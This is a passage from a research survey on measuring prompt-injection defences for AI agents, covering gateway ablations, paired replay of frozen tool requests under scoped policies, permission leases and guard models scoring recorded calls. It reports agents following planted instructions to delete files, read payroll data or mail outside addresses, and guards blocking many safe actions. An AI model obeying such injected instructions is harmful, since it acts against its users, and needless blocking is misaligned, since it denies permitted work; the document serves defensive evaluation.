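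A repaired classifier may still be mediocre, so the researchers also tried a stronger one. Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier for prompt injection, had an AUC of 0.916 on the prompts that reached the arbitrator, compared with 0.368 for the original arbitrator. Replacing the arbitrator with it changed 16 of 25,000 decisions, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse. It correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts as benign, but the gateway released none of them.

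The high share of attacks only partly explains this. On a separate set of 3,003 inputs drawn from public collections, only 47.81% of the inputs that reached the arbitrator were malicious, so there was much more to gain from distinguishing harmless inputs from malicious ones. Prompt Guard 2 still changed no decisions. Among the real e-mails, documents and user prompts in that set, it labelled 114 harmless inputs benign, but the gateway blocked all 114. An owner who wanted fewer false alarms would have to change the release rules before switching to a better arbitrator.

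The same classifier, Prompt Guard 2, had much more influence in the second tier, where it helped decide which prompts went to review. There it changed 1,015 decisions, raised recall to 81.31% and lowered the false-positive rate to 3.69%. Adding it as the arbitrator as well changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The new risk scores let benign verdicts pass the allow-hint rail 735 times, though none had passed it in the control run. The limit of 152 therefore applies only to one configuration of BARBICAN, and changing an earlier stage can raise it.

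The arbitrator also slows the gateway. In a second series of runs, fixing the verdict at "malicious" cut the average time per request from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds, because the classifier no longer had to run. On this benchmark, a gateway with that fixed verdict in place of the arbitrator would have been faster and caught 12 more attacks. That might not be safe with different traffic or release rules.

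### When deletion gives a fair answer

Deletion works better for the post-allow escalation because removing this step doesn't also remove another rule. Switching it off lost 1,146 detections and removed 75 false alarms, a larger effect than deleting the arbitrator. The step receives 15,605 requests, of which 22.75% are attacks, and blocks 1,221. Blocking the same number at random would have caught about 278 attacks instead of 1,146, so the step does distinguish attacks from other requests.

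The effect of removing a check is also easier to interpret when every check runs on every input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested NeMo Guardrails, a public toolkit, with two active checks. One is a trained classifier, and the other measures the text's length and how predictable it is to a language model. Together they caught 94.9% of the attacks in the separate test set but also flagged 32.2% of the harmless inputs. Detection fell to 38.7% without the classifier and to 70.3% without the other check.

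In these results, the two checks contribute 56.2 and 24.6 percentage points, each the share of attacks that only that check catches. Both checks catch another 14.1% of attacks, which don't count toward either check when one is deleted at a time. The first two figures show what would be lost by removing either check, but their sum understates what the two checks do together.

### The same problem in an earlier gateway

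In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their earlier gateway, CASCADE. CASCADE can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person, and it sends some of the referred requests to a language model for review. That review model judged 1,628 of the 5,000 test inputs, 92.94% of which were attacks. With only blocks counted as detections, it disagreed with a stub that labels every input malicious on 136 of them. The model was right on 66 of those and the stub on 70.

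The review model still shortened the queue for human reviewers by turning 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them attacks. If the evaluator counts a referral as a detection, the results are identical with and without the model.

This matters for a check that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose, in which the evaluator looks for useless stages by replacing a stage's output with a constant and seeing whether the metrics change. The check needs only one extra run, and it would have exposed BARBICAN's broken arbitrator. But it can wrongly flag a useful stage if the metrics leave out part of what the stage does. If it were applied to CASCADE with referrals counted as detections, it would flag a model that settled 1,492 cases. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to count allowed, referred and blocked requests separately.

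CASCADE's original ablation had a more basic fault. It compared the rule engine alone with the full pipeline and attributed the difference to the added stages. The later audit found that the pipeline used a different rule engine, which flagged 3,707 inputs while the standalone one flagged 2,216. The pipeline detected a net 1,173 more attacks, but that comparison can't show how many of those were due to the added stages.

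Ablation is nonetheless standard practice. Of the six published defences for MCP that the audit reviewed, four report some form of ablation, and a fifth divides the credit among its stages without disabling any. As far as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could tell, none of the layered defences they cite reports what share of the inputs reaching an ablated stage are attacks. They recommend publishing that share with every ablation result, and publishing a substitution result alongside every deletion result.

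### Why every prompt had to run again

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put all 25,000 prompts through the live gateway for every configuration, 15 in the first series and 12 in the second. Recalculating the final decisions from the control run's stored results would have taken less work, but the components they wanted to test come before the policy stage, so stored policy results would already contain those components' effects.

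In the stored results, a prompt that reached the arbitrator has the status "review". Switching off the arbitrator changes that status to "allow", and a different release rule then applies. A calculation that kept the stored status would have continued to apply the default rule and missed most of the 674 changes. Sending the same tool request to several authorization policies, as Hagverdiyev does, avoids this error as long as each policy makes a new decision.

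Running the system live measured the gateway's reaction to a changed step along with the step itself. A calculation from stored results had missed this reaction. BARBICAN has an undocumented rule that lowers both thresholds once more than 62.5% of a user's requests have been refused or held. The benchmark sends every prompt as the same user, so when the researchers made the post-allow escalation block everything it received, the rule took effect before the first measured prompt and stayed in effect throughout. The number of prompts reaching the arbitrator doubled to 14,944, and 13,934 final decisions differed from the control.

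All these results come from one team studying gateways it built itself. This gave the team the access it needed to change individual stages, but also let it choose which experiments to run. The team has released the records of each run, so others can check the calculations. The source code is part of an unfinished thesis and has not been published, so nobody outside the team can repeat the runs yet. About 82% of the prompts came from the project's own generator, and the team has not tested a routed gateway built by anyone else.

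The prompts were also independent test items, with no agent acting on the gateway's decisions. The bound limits how many decisions the arbitrator can change on a fixed set of inputs, but not the end-to-end effect, which also depends on the calls an agent would propose after a block.

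## Replaying one tool request under four authorization policies

The BARBICAN prompts came from a benchmark, so the gateway's decisions could not change them. But an agent writes its own tool requests, so one policy can look safer than another just because the model happened to propose something harmless in that run. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), changing only the random seed reversed about 10% of the verdicts for one agent on whether an attack had succeeded.

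Hagverdiyev removes this variation with a method he calls paired replay, in which the model chooses a tool request once and every policy receives that same request. This gives the most direct measurement of the fixed-request effect so far, though it comes from a single-author preprint.

### How the request is frozen

Each scenario starts with an ordinary task, such as summarising a file. The attack is in the content that the agent retrieves while doing the task.

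1. The model sees the user's task and the available tools, and asks for the content it needs. The test software submits this first request under all four policies and continues only if the request is permitted and returns the same content each time.
2. The model reads the content, including the planted instruction, and proposes its next call. The software samples this call once and freezes its action, resource and arguments.
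3. The software resets the service and repeats the earlier steps, which restores the files or accounts to the state they were in when the model chose.
4. The software submits the frozen request under one policy, records the result, and goes back to step 3 for the next policy.
5. If a policy denies the request, the model sees the denial and makes one further decision.

The reset is needed because tool calls change the environment. If the first policy allowed the agent to delete a file, the same request would return a "not found" error under a second policy that also allowed it, and this effect of testing order would look like a difference in safety between the policies.

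Each policy controls access to the service that holds the files. The broad credential is a signed token that is valid for the task but does not limit what the agent may do. The three scoped policies also check the action and resource against a short list that the researcher wrote for that task. The scoped JSON Web Token (JWT) contains this list. DPoP adds a cryptographic proof that the sender is the token's rightful holder. Open Policy Agent (OPA) makes the decision in a program separate from the service.

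### Compromise and harmful execution

Hagverdiyev writes a request as $q=(a,r,x)$, where $a$ is the action, $r$ the resource and $x$ the arguments. $I_t$ is what task $t$ permits. The model is compromised if it selects a request outside $I_t$:

$$C(q,t)=\mathbb{1}[q\notin I_t]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Harmful execution also requires the request to run. With $Y(q,p)$ as the result of the request under policy $p$,

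$$H(q,p,t)=C(q,t)\,\mathbb{1}[Y(q,p)=\text{executed}]$$

$C$ does not depend on $p$, because the model chose the request before any policy responded to it. The policies can differ only in $H$. The fixed-request effect of using policy $p_1$ instead of $p_0$, or the paired contrast, is therefore

$$\Delta(p_1,p_0)=H(q,p_1,t)-H(q,p_0,t)$$

In one scenario, the user wants a summary of report.txt and forbids any changes, so the list permits only reading that file. The file contains an instruction to delete it. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, proposes the deletion, so $C=1$. The service deletes the file under the broad credential ($H=1$) and returns an error under each scoped policy ($H=0$). The contrast between scoped and broad is $0-1=-1$, which means that scoping prevented one harmful execution. The table below adds two other requests from the same experiment.

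| What the task permits | What the model proposes | Broad credential | Scoped policies | $\Delta$ (scoped, broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read report.txt | Delete report.txt | File deleted | Denied | −1 |
| Read inventory.csv | Read payroll.csv | Contents returned | Denied | −1 |
| List the calendar "project" | List the calendar "project-1" | Not found | Denied | 0 |

The payroll request uses a permitted action on a forbidden resource, so a scorer that checked only the tool's name couldn't distinguish it from the user's own task. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 21.7% when one set of traces was scored by tool name alone, and 1.2% when the arguments were checked as well, because the name-only scorer had counted legitimate calls as attacks. The payroll request also changes no files, so an evaluator looking only for altered data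 would miss it. *SafeClawBench* (2026), another agent benchmark, scores attempted calls, changes of state and harmful outcomes separately.

In the third row, all the scoped policies denied the request, but the denial prevented nothing because the service couldn't find that calendar.

### Denials and prevented harms

The corpus has 128 hand-written scenarios, eight for each combination of four domains (files, calendar, mail and payments) and four attack goals (destruction, disclosure, external side effects and wider authority). Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters ran each attacked scenario ten times at temperature 0.7. All but 7 of the 6,400 runs reached the planted content, and 6,374 then produced a valid decision.

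| Model | Out-of-scope requests | Executed under the broad credential | Failed anyway | Harmful execution rate under the broad credential (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 182 | 35.5% (27.3–43.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 38 | 37.8% (30.5–45.9) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 164 | 36.7% (29.4–44.2) |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 21 | 10.4% (5.6–15.7) |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 | 8.9% (4.2–14.2) |
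| All five | 2,054 | 1,649 | 405 | – |

Each scoped policy denied all 2,054 out-of-scope requests, so its average fixed-request effect was to reduce harmful execution by 8.9 to 37.8 percentage points, depending on the model. None of the policies denied any of the 2,463 permitted requests.

Running each scenario ten times added very little precision. Hagverdiyev calculated the intervals by resampling whole scenarios, and they are about as wide as they would be with 128 single draws. This suggests that a model usually did much the same thing on each run of a given scenario.

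An evaluator who counted denials would credit each scoped policy with 2,054 prevented harms. That is 405 too many, because 405 of the denied requests, including the one for "project-1", also failed under the broad credential. Excluding them changes which model appears to benefit most. Gemma has more denials than Llama 3.1 (636 against 522) but fewer prevented harms (454 against 484), because 29% of its forbidden requests would have failed anyway, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1. The intervals overlap heavily, so neither ranking is firm.

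The gap can be much larger. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of agent runtimes, took 241 denied calls and executed each from the state in which the agent had proposed it. Only 5 achieved an attacker's goal. Some of the other denials may still have been useful, since an attack can take several calls.

### Why the scoped policies score zero

The scoped policies enforce the same list that defines compromise, so a policy that works as written will always have zero harmful executions. This makes the zeros less impressive than they look, and Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result. The experiment still shows that the implementation works and measures how often the forbidden requests would have succeeded without it.

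An evaluator can detect a gate's failures only by judging harm against a standard other than the gate's own rule. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) uses a separate check on what each call did. In the paper's live runs, two open models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and a gate with task-specific permissions admitted it in 1.3% and 7.7%.

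A list of actions and resources also leaves some misuse undetected. In one of Hagverdiyev's development pilots, the agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the scoped policy allowed both because the list doesn't limit how often a payment can be made. Writing the list is also difficult. Hagverdiyev reports that the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which derives permissions from the user's request, could authorize only 71 of 100 tasks without asking the user for more, but all 100 after the task descriptions were refined.

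The three scoped policies also tie because the main experiment never tests what distinguishes them. DPoP, for instance, protects against stolen tokens, but no attacker in these scenarios steals one. The DPoP implementation passed all eight of its separate checks, which covered theft.

The 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B is specific to these scenarios. Shaw tested a model of the same name and size on different attacks. It followed none of the 43 planted instructions, though it read the file or message containing the instruction in 41 cases. Shaw's attacks were subtler and took several steps, and he warns that the model might still follow cruder ones.

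Hagverdiyev also tried two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. They made 487 valid decisions after reading planted instructions, and none was out of scope. Because $C=0$ throughout, $H$ is 0 under every policy and the contrast is always 0. These models made no forbidden requests, so we can't tell from this test how the policies would treat one. An evaluator could submit invented requests, but the result would no longer describe requests the model had chosen.

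### Why recovery after a denial is unpaired

The pairing ends at the first denial because the model's input is no longer the same under every policy. Hagverdiyev therefore samples a new decision after each denial and leaves these decisions out of the comparison between policies.

After the scoped JWT policy denied the "project-1" request, Llama 3.1 requested the same calendar again and was denied again. After the DPoP and OPA denials, it requested the correct calendar and got it. All three policies had returned the same error code. With only one draw per policy, we can't tell whether the policy affected the model's next choice.

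The share of denials followed by a "safe continuation" ranged from 83 of 154 (54%) for Mistral with the scoped JWT to 113 of 113 (100%) for Qwen3 with every scoped policy. For each model, the share was nearly the same under all three policies, so most of the variation comes from differences between the models.

A continuation counts as safe if the model makes a permitted call that succeeds, or makes no call. After the denied deletion of report.txt, Gemma made no further call under any of the scoped policies. These continuations all count as safe, but the score doesn't measure whether the user got a correct summary. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* found a similar problem in a test of a defence that adds warnings to the prompt. Of 110 attacks that succeeded on an undefended agent but failed on the defended one, 76 ended without the defended agent calling any tool. The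 benchmark counted all 76 as thwarted attacks.

Hagverdiyev recorded no harmful executions during recovery. The same scoped policy was still checking the models' calls, so this result does not show that the models had stopped attempting harmful ones. The experiment also allowed only one decision after each denial. An agent in use may make many more, and predicting those takes a different kind of experiment.

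### When pairing adds no precision

Evaluators usually pair comparisons to reduce random error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing when two models answer the same questions, because they tend to find the same ones hard and this shared variation cancels in the difference. The same reasoning applies to two policies. If $X$ and $Y$ are the harmful-execution outcomes under two policies,

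$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Testing two policies on the same requests usually makes the covariance between their results positive, which reduces the variance of the difference. The covariance is zero if each policy receives its own independently sampled requests.

Suppose a broad policy executes a harmful request in 40% of cases, and a narrower policy stops exactly half of those. The variances are $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ and $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. With independent samples, the variance of the difference is $0.24+0.16=0.40$. With paired requests, the covariance is $0.2-0.4\times0.2=0.12$, so the variance of the difference falls to $0.40-2\times0.12=0.16$. The paired design would therefore need only 40% as many requests per policy for the same precision.

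In Hagverdiyev's data, the scoped outcome is always zero. A constant has no variance and no covariance with anything, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

whether the requests are paired or not. He had specified in advance that he would look for a practical gain in precision, and he reports that he didn't find one. He simulated 10,000 evaluations from the recorded decisions, using both designs. With one draw per scenario, their average errors differed by less than 0.02 percentage points for every model.

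Pairing would be more useful for comparing two imperfect gates, because it would show which calls each gate stops as well as improve precision. Suppose gate A stops only deletions, gate B stops only payments, and a model proposes 10 harmful calls of each kind. If the gates are tested on separate samples like this, each lets through about 10 harmful calls, and the evaluator sees no difference between them. Testing both gates on the same 20 calls shows that they disagree on every call and that using both would stop them all.

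The two designs estimate the same average effect on the first request after exposure, because the model has not yet received a response from either policy. But only the paired design shows which requests account for that effect. Over longer episodes, the averages also differ because the model reacts to denials.

### Six tasks from AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated services while an attacker plants instructions in the data. Hagverdiyev ran three of its banking tasks and three of its calendar tasks with Llama 3.2 3B. He used the benchmark's scoring but wrote the attack text himself. In half the runs, the policies shared the model's decisions until they diverged. In the other half, he sampled the model's decisions independently for each policy. The table combines both designs.

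| Content | Policy | User's task completed | Attack flagged as successful | Runs that reached the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Broad | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Harmless | Scoped | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 | – |
| With attack | Broad | 5 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| With attack | Scoped | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

The difference in attack flags is in the expected direction, but the agent was barely competent at the tasks. A third of the 96 runs ended with an invalid tool call. On the refund task, the agent never reached the planted text, so those runs count as attack-free under either policy even though they test neither. It also never completed the rent task. The agent completed so few tasks under the broad credential that this comparison could miss serious damage a scoped policy would do to a capable agent's work.

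The paired runs showed a difference of 58.3 percentage points in attack flags, and the independent runs showed 33.3. With only six tasks, the 95% intervals run from 25.0 to 91.7 and from 8.3 to 66.7, so the gap between the designs could easily be due to chance. The banking scorer is also imperfect because it can flag a transfer to the attacker without checking whether the agent disclosed the information the attack asked for.

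### CreepScope: scripted workflows, then a live agent

Hagverdiyev's scoped policies keep the same permissions throughout the task. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a permission remains active after the agent has finished with it. They first test this without a model. They wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations, and ran each workflow's sequence of calls under four policies. Full Access grants every permission in the domain. Static Task Scope grants everything the task will need from the start. Monotonic On-Demand grants each permission when the agent first needs it and never withdraws it. Step Lease grants only what the current step needs and withdraws it afterwards.

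They measure excess permission by counting, at each step, the permissions that are available but not needed:

$$\mathrm{CSE}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|A_t\setminus P_t^*|$$

Capability-step exposure (CSE) is the number of unneeded permissions available at each step, summed over all steps. $A_t$ is the set of permissions available at step $t$, and $P_t^*$ is the set that the step requires. In a workflow that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, Static Task Scope has two unneeded permissions at each of the three steps, so its CSE is 6. Monotonic On-Demand has none at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, so its CSE is 3. Step Lease has a CSE of 0.

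Exposure across the 12 workflows averaged 117.33 under Full Access, 26 under Static Task Scope, 13 under Monotonic On-Demand and 0 under Step Lease. Keeping permissions after their last use accounted for 13 under each of the first three policies. Granting permissions later, as Monotonic On-Demand does, therefore halved the total from 26 to 13 but did not change how much outdated permission an attacker could use.

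These numbers follow from the scripts and the policies' rules, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The replay checks that the software implements the rules correctly and shows where each policy leaves excess permissions. It can't show whether a model would misuse those permissions, or whether an agent could finish its work under Step Lease.

The researchers ran a live agent, Qwen2 7B, on one mail workflow, in which it reads a message, drafts a reply, sends it and archives the original. In the attacked episodes, the delivery receipt contains an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The agent attempted the second send in all 12 attacked episodes. The service executed it in all 9 episodes under the policies that keep permissions and in none of the 3 under Step Lease. After each Step Lease denial, the agent archived the original message. It completed the required steps in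 all 24 episodes, attacked or not.

Static Task Scope failed here because its permissions are less specific than those in Hagverdiyev's scoped policies, which also last for the whole task but stopped every out-of-scope request. CreepScope's software checks only the name of the permission, so permission to send mail covers any recipient. Hagverdiyev's lists also name the resource, which for mail is the recipient, so they would have blocked the outside address. Step Lease stopped the second send because permission to send mail had expired, but it would not have stopped the agent from sending its first message to the wrong person.

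Unlike Hagverdiyev, Yu and colleagues let the agent choose its actions anew under each policy in the live runs. This did not distort the comparison, because the agent attempted the attack every time. If the agent had attempted the second send in only some episodes, three runs per policy would have been far too few to separate the policy's effect from chance. The three random seeds also produced identical sequences of actions, so the 12 attacked episodes are closer to one observation per policy than to three. Step Lease relies on the researchers' script to specify which permission each step needs, whereas a deployed system would have to determine this without the script.

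## Scoring a guard on recorded tool calls, then in live runs

Hagverdiyev's scoped policies were short lists, so a reader could see how they would treat a given request. Many guards are language models, and evaluators have to run one on a call to learn how it treats that call. They usually collect hundreds or thousands of steps from agent episodes, label each one safe or unsafe, and count how often the guard agrees with the labels. This is large-scale replay, and its results can differ greatly from the guard's end-to-end effect. In *OSGuard*, a guard that labelled 80% of recorded actions correctly did not change the share of tasks completed safely.

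### Treating the guard as a classifier

The two basic measures are the miss rate, which is the share of violating calls that the guard allows, and the false-block rate, which is the share of permitted calls that it blocks. Many papers also report F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of blocks that stopped a real violation) with recall $R$ (one minus the miss rate):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

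F1 depends heavily on which steps are in the test. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examined two sets of recorded steps from *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced the guard TS-Guard. In one set, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, so labeling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.90 for TS-Guard. The harmful episodes in that set are also much longer than the harmless ones, averaging 7.3 steps against 1.7. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger weighted every episode equally, TS-Guard's F1 fell to 0.72, although its answers had not changed.

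Long episodes also give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested a guard on VIOLA, a set of recorded episodes with about 15 calls each. The guard blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 harmless episodes. If errors were independent, a false-block rate of only 7% per call would be enough to produce that result:

$$1-0.93^{15}\approx0.66$$

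A false-block rate that looks tolerable on single calls can therefore make a guard unusable for long tasks, at least if each block ends the episode.

### The case for recorded inputs

As in Hagverdiyev's paired replay, every guard receives identical calls, so a difference between two guards can't come from the agent. The test can also cost far less than one live pass through an agent benchmark. Demirkiran and Ernstberger paid $3.41 for 960 judgments by Claude Haiku 4.5.

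An evaluator can also score stored answers again under a different rule. The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* returns a level from 0 (pass) to 4 (block), and in the main test only level 4 stops a call. Two versions of the guard, trained on slightly different data, missed violations in 8.2% and 10.8% of the attacked episodes. Without running either version again, Shang and colleagues counted every level from 2 upwards as a block, and the figures fell to 3.0% and 2.8%. The first version's apparent advantage therefore depended on the blocking rule.

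Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, builds a whole system around repeatable decisions. Faramesh is a gate that converts each proposed call into a standard form, so that two differently formatted requests for the same action look identical. It then computes

$$d=f(A,P,S)$$

where $A$ is the call, $P$ the policy, $S$ the state of the environment and $d$ the decision. The same three inputs always give the same decision. In one example, the gate refers an e-mail to a person for approval. Replaying the call under the same policy and state gives the same result, and replaying it under a stricter policy gives a denial.

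Fatmi leaves the agent's reasoning out of the function because including it would make decisions impossible to reproduce. This is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know why a payment went through, or for a company that wants to know which of last month's calls a new policy would refuse. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent decision records, Styra and Permit.io already sell similar software that replays past authorization decisions under changed policies.

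But $f$ has no term for what the agent does after a denial. Fatmi, who develops Faramesh, tested it with generated requests on a single computer, which is enough to check that decisions repeat but not to measure an end-to-end effect. A guard that is a language model doesn't guarantee that decisions repeat, since it can answer the same question differently each time.

### Sixty-four frozen steps and a reworded tag

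Recorded steps can also contain clues that have little to do with danger. The second set of steps Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined comes from AgentDojo, whose attacks usually arrive inside a tag reading "INFORMATION". All 352 unsafe steps have this tag in their history, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Tool names are another clue. A lookup table based solely on which tools usually appear in unsafe steps gets an F1 of 0.90, but only 0.50 in a domain the table doesn't cover.

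A guard might be using the same clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. But tagged steps also contain attacks, so some extra caution would be justified, and the correlation alone doesn't show that the tag's wording matters.

To test this, the researchers selected 64 tagged steps, half safe and half unsafe, before running any guard on the edited versions. They rewrote each step in four ways, trying to keep the proposed action the same. One edit changed the tag to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", another replaced tool names with meaningless codes, and a third did both. The fourth changed only the spacing of the data, as a placebo. Haiku judged the original and the four edited versions of each step three times each, for 960 calls in all.

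| Version of the step | Safe calls blocked by Haiku, out of 96 | Accuracy on all 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 73.4% |
| Tag reworded | 35 | 81.8% |
| Tool names replaced by codes | 73 | 62.0% |
| Both changes | 46 | 76.0% |
| Spacing only | 48 | 75.0% |

Haiku blocked every unsafe call in every version, but its false-block rate on the same 32 safe actions ranged from 36% to 76%, depending on the wording around them. The changes from rewording the tag and coding the tool names both remain clearly different from zero after subtracting the placebo effect, though the change from rewording the tag comes from only 6 of the 64 steps.

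Some of this may be sensible behaviour, because the new tag describes the source of the text more clearly, and a guard has less information when a tool is called "tool_" followed by random characters. Nobody did a blind check of whether the original labels still fit the edited steps. The effect also varies by model. The blocking rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed by 0.0 and 1.0 percentage points under the same two main edits, and a compressed copy of TS-Guard changed 3 of 64 decisions when the tag changed.

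Comparing guards on recorded calls therefore also requires the software to present those calls the same way each time. Haiku's 73% accuracy applies to one particular tag and set of tool names, and a company with different software might get a different number.

### AgentPolicyForge: whose calls did the guards judge?

Shang and colleagues compare an agent that enforces a policy itself with guards that filter the agent's tool calls. Each episode has a policy, such as a $500 limit on transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a request designed to produce a violation, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, proposes tool calls in response. The agent does not have the policy when it generates the calls that the guards filter.

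The guards then judge these stored calls in order, and the first block ends the episode. An attack succeeds if a violating call gets through before that. Each cell in the table gives two results, the first for scenarios that resemble the training data of the guard in the last row, and the second for scenarios from groups absent from that data.

| What enforces the policy | Attacked episodes with a violation | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
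|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent doesn't know the policy) | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| The agent, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% / 28.3% | 2.8% / 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.6% / 13.8% | 15.1% / 19.1% |
| Clef-Flash | 13.5% / 10.5% | 12.2% / 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for this task | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

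Adding GPT-6 Luna, Clef-Flash or Haiku as a guard works about as well as telling the agent the policy. These guards let violations through in 10% to 17% of episodes. The rate in the first row was almost certain to be close to 100%, because Shang and colleagues kept an attacked episode only if the uninformed agent had proposed a violating call. That rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an uninformed agent would break such policies in ordinary use.

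All the guards judged the same calls, so their rows can be compared. Haiku had fewer misses and fewer false blocks than Luna on the first set of scenarios. Comparing PolicyGuard-4B with Haiku is harder, because PolicyGuard-4B had far more misses but blocked fewer harmless episodes.

The comparison between the informed agent and the guards is less controlled, because the informed agent chose new actions after reading the policy, while the guards could only accept or reject calls from an agent that had never read it. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a comparison of two enforcement setups. They report that the trained guard reduces attack success by 40% to 44% relative to the informed agent.

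A developer would more likely use both, and the table can't say what a guard adds to an agent that already knows the rules. The first set has 535 attacked episodes. The informed agent committed a violation in 79 of them, and the trained guard missed one in 44. Suppose that the informed agent's remaining violations were the same calls that the guard had already judged. With both in place, a violation would succeed only where both failed, which could be anywhere from 0 to 44 episodes. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number would be

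$$535\times\frac{79}{535}\times\frac{44}{535}\approx6.5$$

There are reasons to expect more than that. An ambiguous policy or a missing detail could easily mislead both the agent and the guard. The informed agent might also propose violations that never appeared in the recorded calls, and then the upper limit of 44 wouldn't hold. An evaluator would have to run the informed agent behind the guard to find out.

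### Traces from an agent that never met the guard

Shang and colleagues end each episode at the first block, so they never score a guard on calls recorded after the point where it would have changed the run. This suits a gate that ends the run but not one that lets the agent retry, because for the first kind a log of ungated runs can contain everything the evaluator needs.

A guard that reads a complete trace may flag harm too late to prevent it. If the agent deletes a file at step 4 and the trace ends at step 9, a guard that labels the whole trace unsafe is scored as correct on a recorded test, but in a live run its verdict would come after the file was deleted. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) tests guards in a live system just before the agent's final reply reaches the user. The paper notes that a guard in this position can prevent only the harm that the reply itself would cause.

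A less obvious problem with replaying a fixed plan through several gates is that the gates may make different decisions. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences of calls that each look acceptable but together exceed what the user authorized. For example, a user asks for free calendar slots, and the agent goes on to search e-mails and message colleagues. The paper's gate, RAC, checks each call against the authority carried forward from earlier accepted steps.

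A language model wrote 300 plans without any information about RAC, and the researchers replayed these plans through RAC and several simpler gates. They scored 898 decisions whose right answer was clear from the calls themselves, including 293 that a gate should block. All 293 came up when there was no gate, and fewer came up when there was one. The first four columns of numbers below are the researchers' figures, and the last is calculated from them.

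| Gate | Violations reached | Blocked | Missed | Recall (blocked ÷ reached) | Share of all 293 that did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | 223 | 207 | 16 | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Tool list and resource history | 237 | 163 | 74 | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Resource history only | 243 | 163 | 80 | 67.1% | 72.7% |
| Tool list only | 237 | 80 | 157 | 33.8% | 46.4% |

The second and third gates each blocked 163 violations, but their recall differs because 237 violations reached one gate and 243 reached the other. These totals probably differ because blocking a step also removes later steps that depend on it. Suppose a plan contains a forbidden e-mail search followed by a forbidden message that depends on the search. A gate that blocks the search never receives the message, so it scores 1 out of 1. A gate that allows the search but blocks the message scores 1 out of 2.

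RAC ranks first whichever column the evaluator uses, but the size of its advantage is less certain. Of the 277 violations that did not run under RAC, it blocked 207, and the other 70 never came up because the plan had already stopped at an earlier block. Counting those 70 as prevented is fair for a plan that stops when blocked. A live agent would have done something else instead, and the fixed plans don't record what.

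RAC missed none of the 1,008 constructed violations, while the best simpler gate missed 509. Like the zeros of Hagverdiyev's scoped policies, RAC's perfect score was to be expected, because the researchers derived both the test labels and RAC's checks from the same specification. RAC missed 16 violations in the plans written by the language model, mostly where a plan referred to earlier notes without enough information about their origin.

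### OSGuard: 80% accuracy on recorded actions

The recorded part of *OSGuard* has 324 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer. For each action, a guard receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a text description of the interface and the proposed action. It must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Human annotators chose the correct labels using the same information.

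Only 107 of the actions come from episodes in which an agent was doing its assigned task. Of these, 58 are closest to the live test because they come from "risk-augmented" tasks, where the researchers changed the computer's files or settings so that an easy route to the goal would damage something. For the 217 actions outside the 107, the researchers interrupted an agent after a few steps and had another model invent a new task and propose an action for it. In 105 of those cases, they told the model to make the action subtly unsafe.

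| Guard | Accuracy on all 324 | On 105 deliberately unsafe proposals | On 58 actions from risk-augmented tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 83.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 74.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 57.1% | 43.1% |
| DeAction, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 35.2% | 46.5% |
| A program that labels everything "allowed" | 24.7% | 0% | 53.4% |
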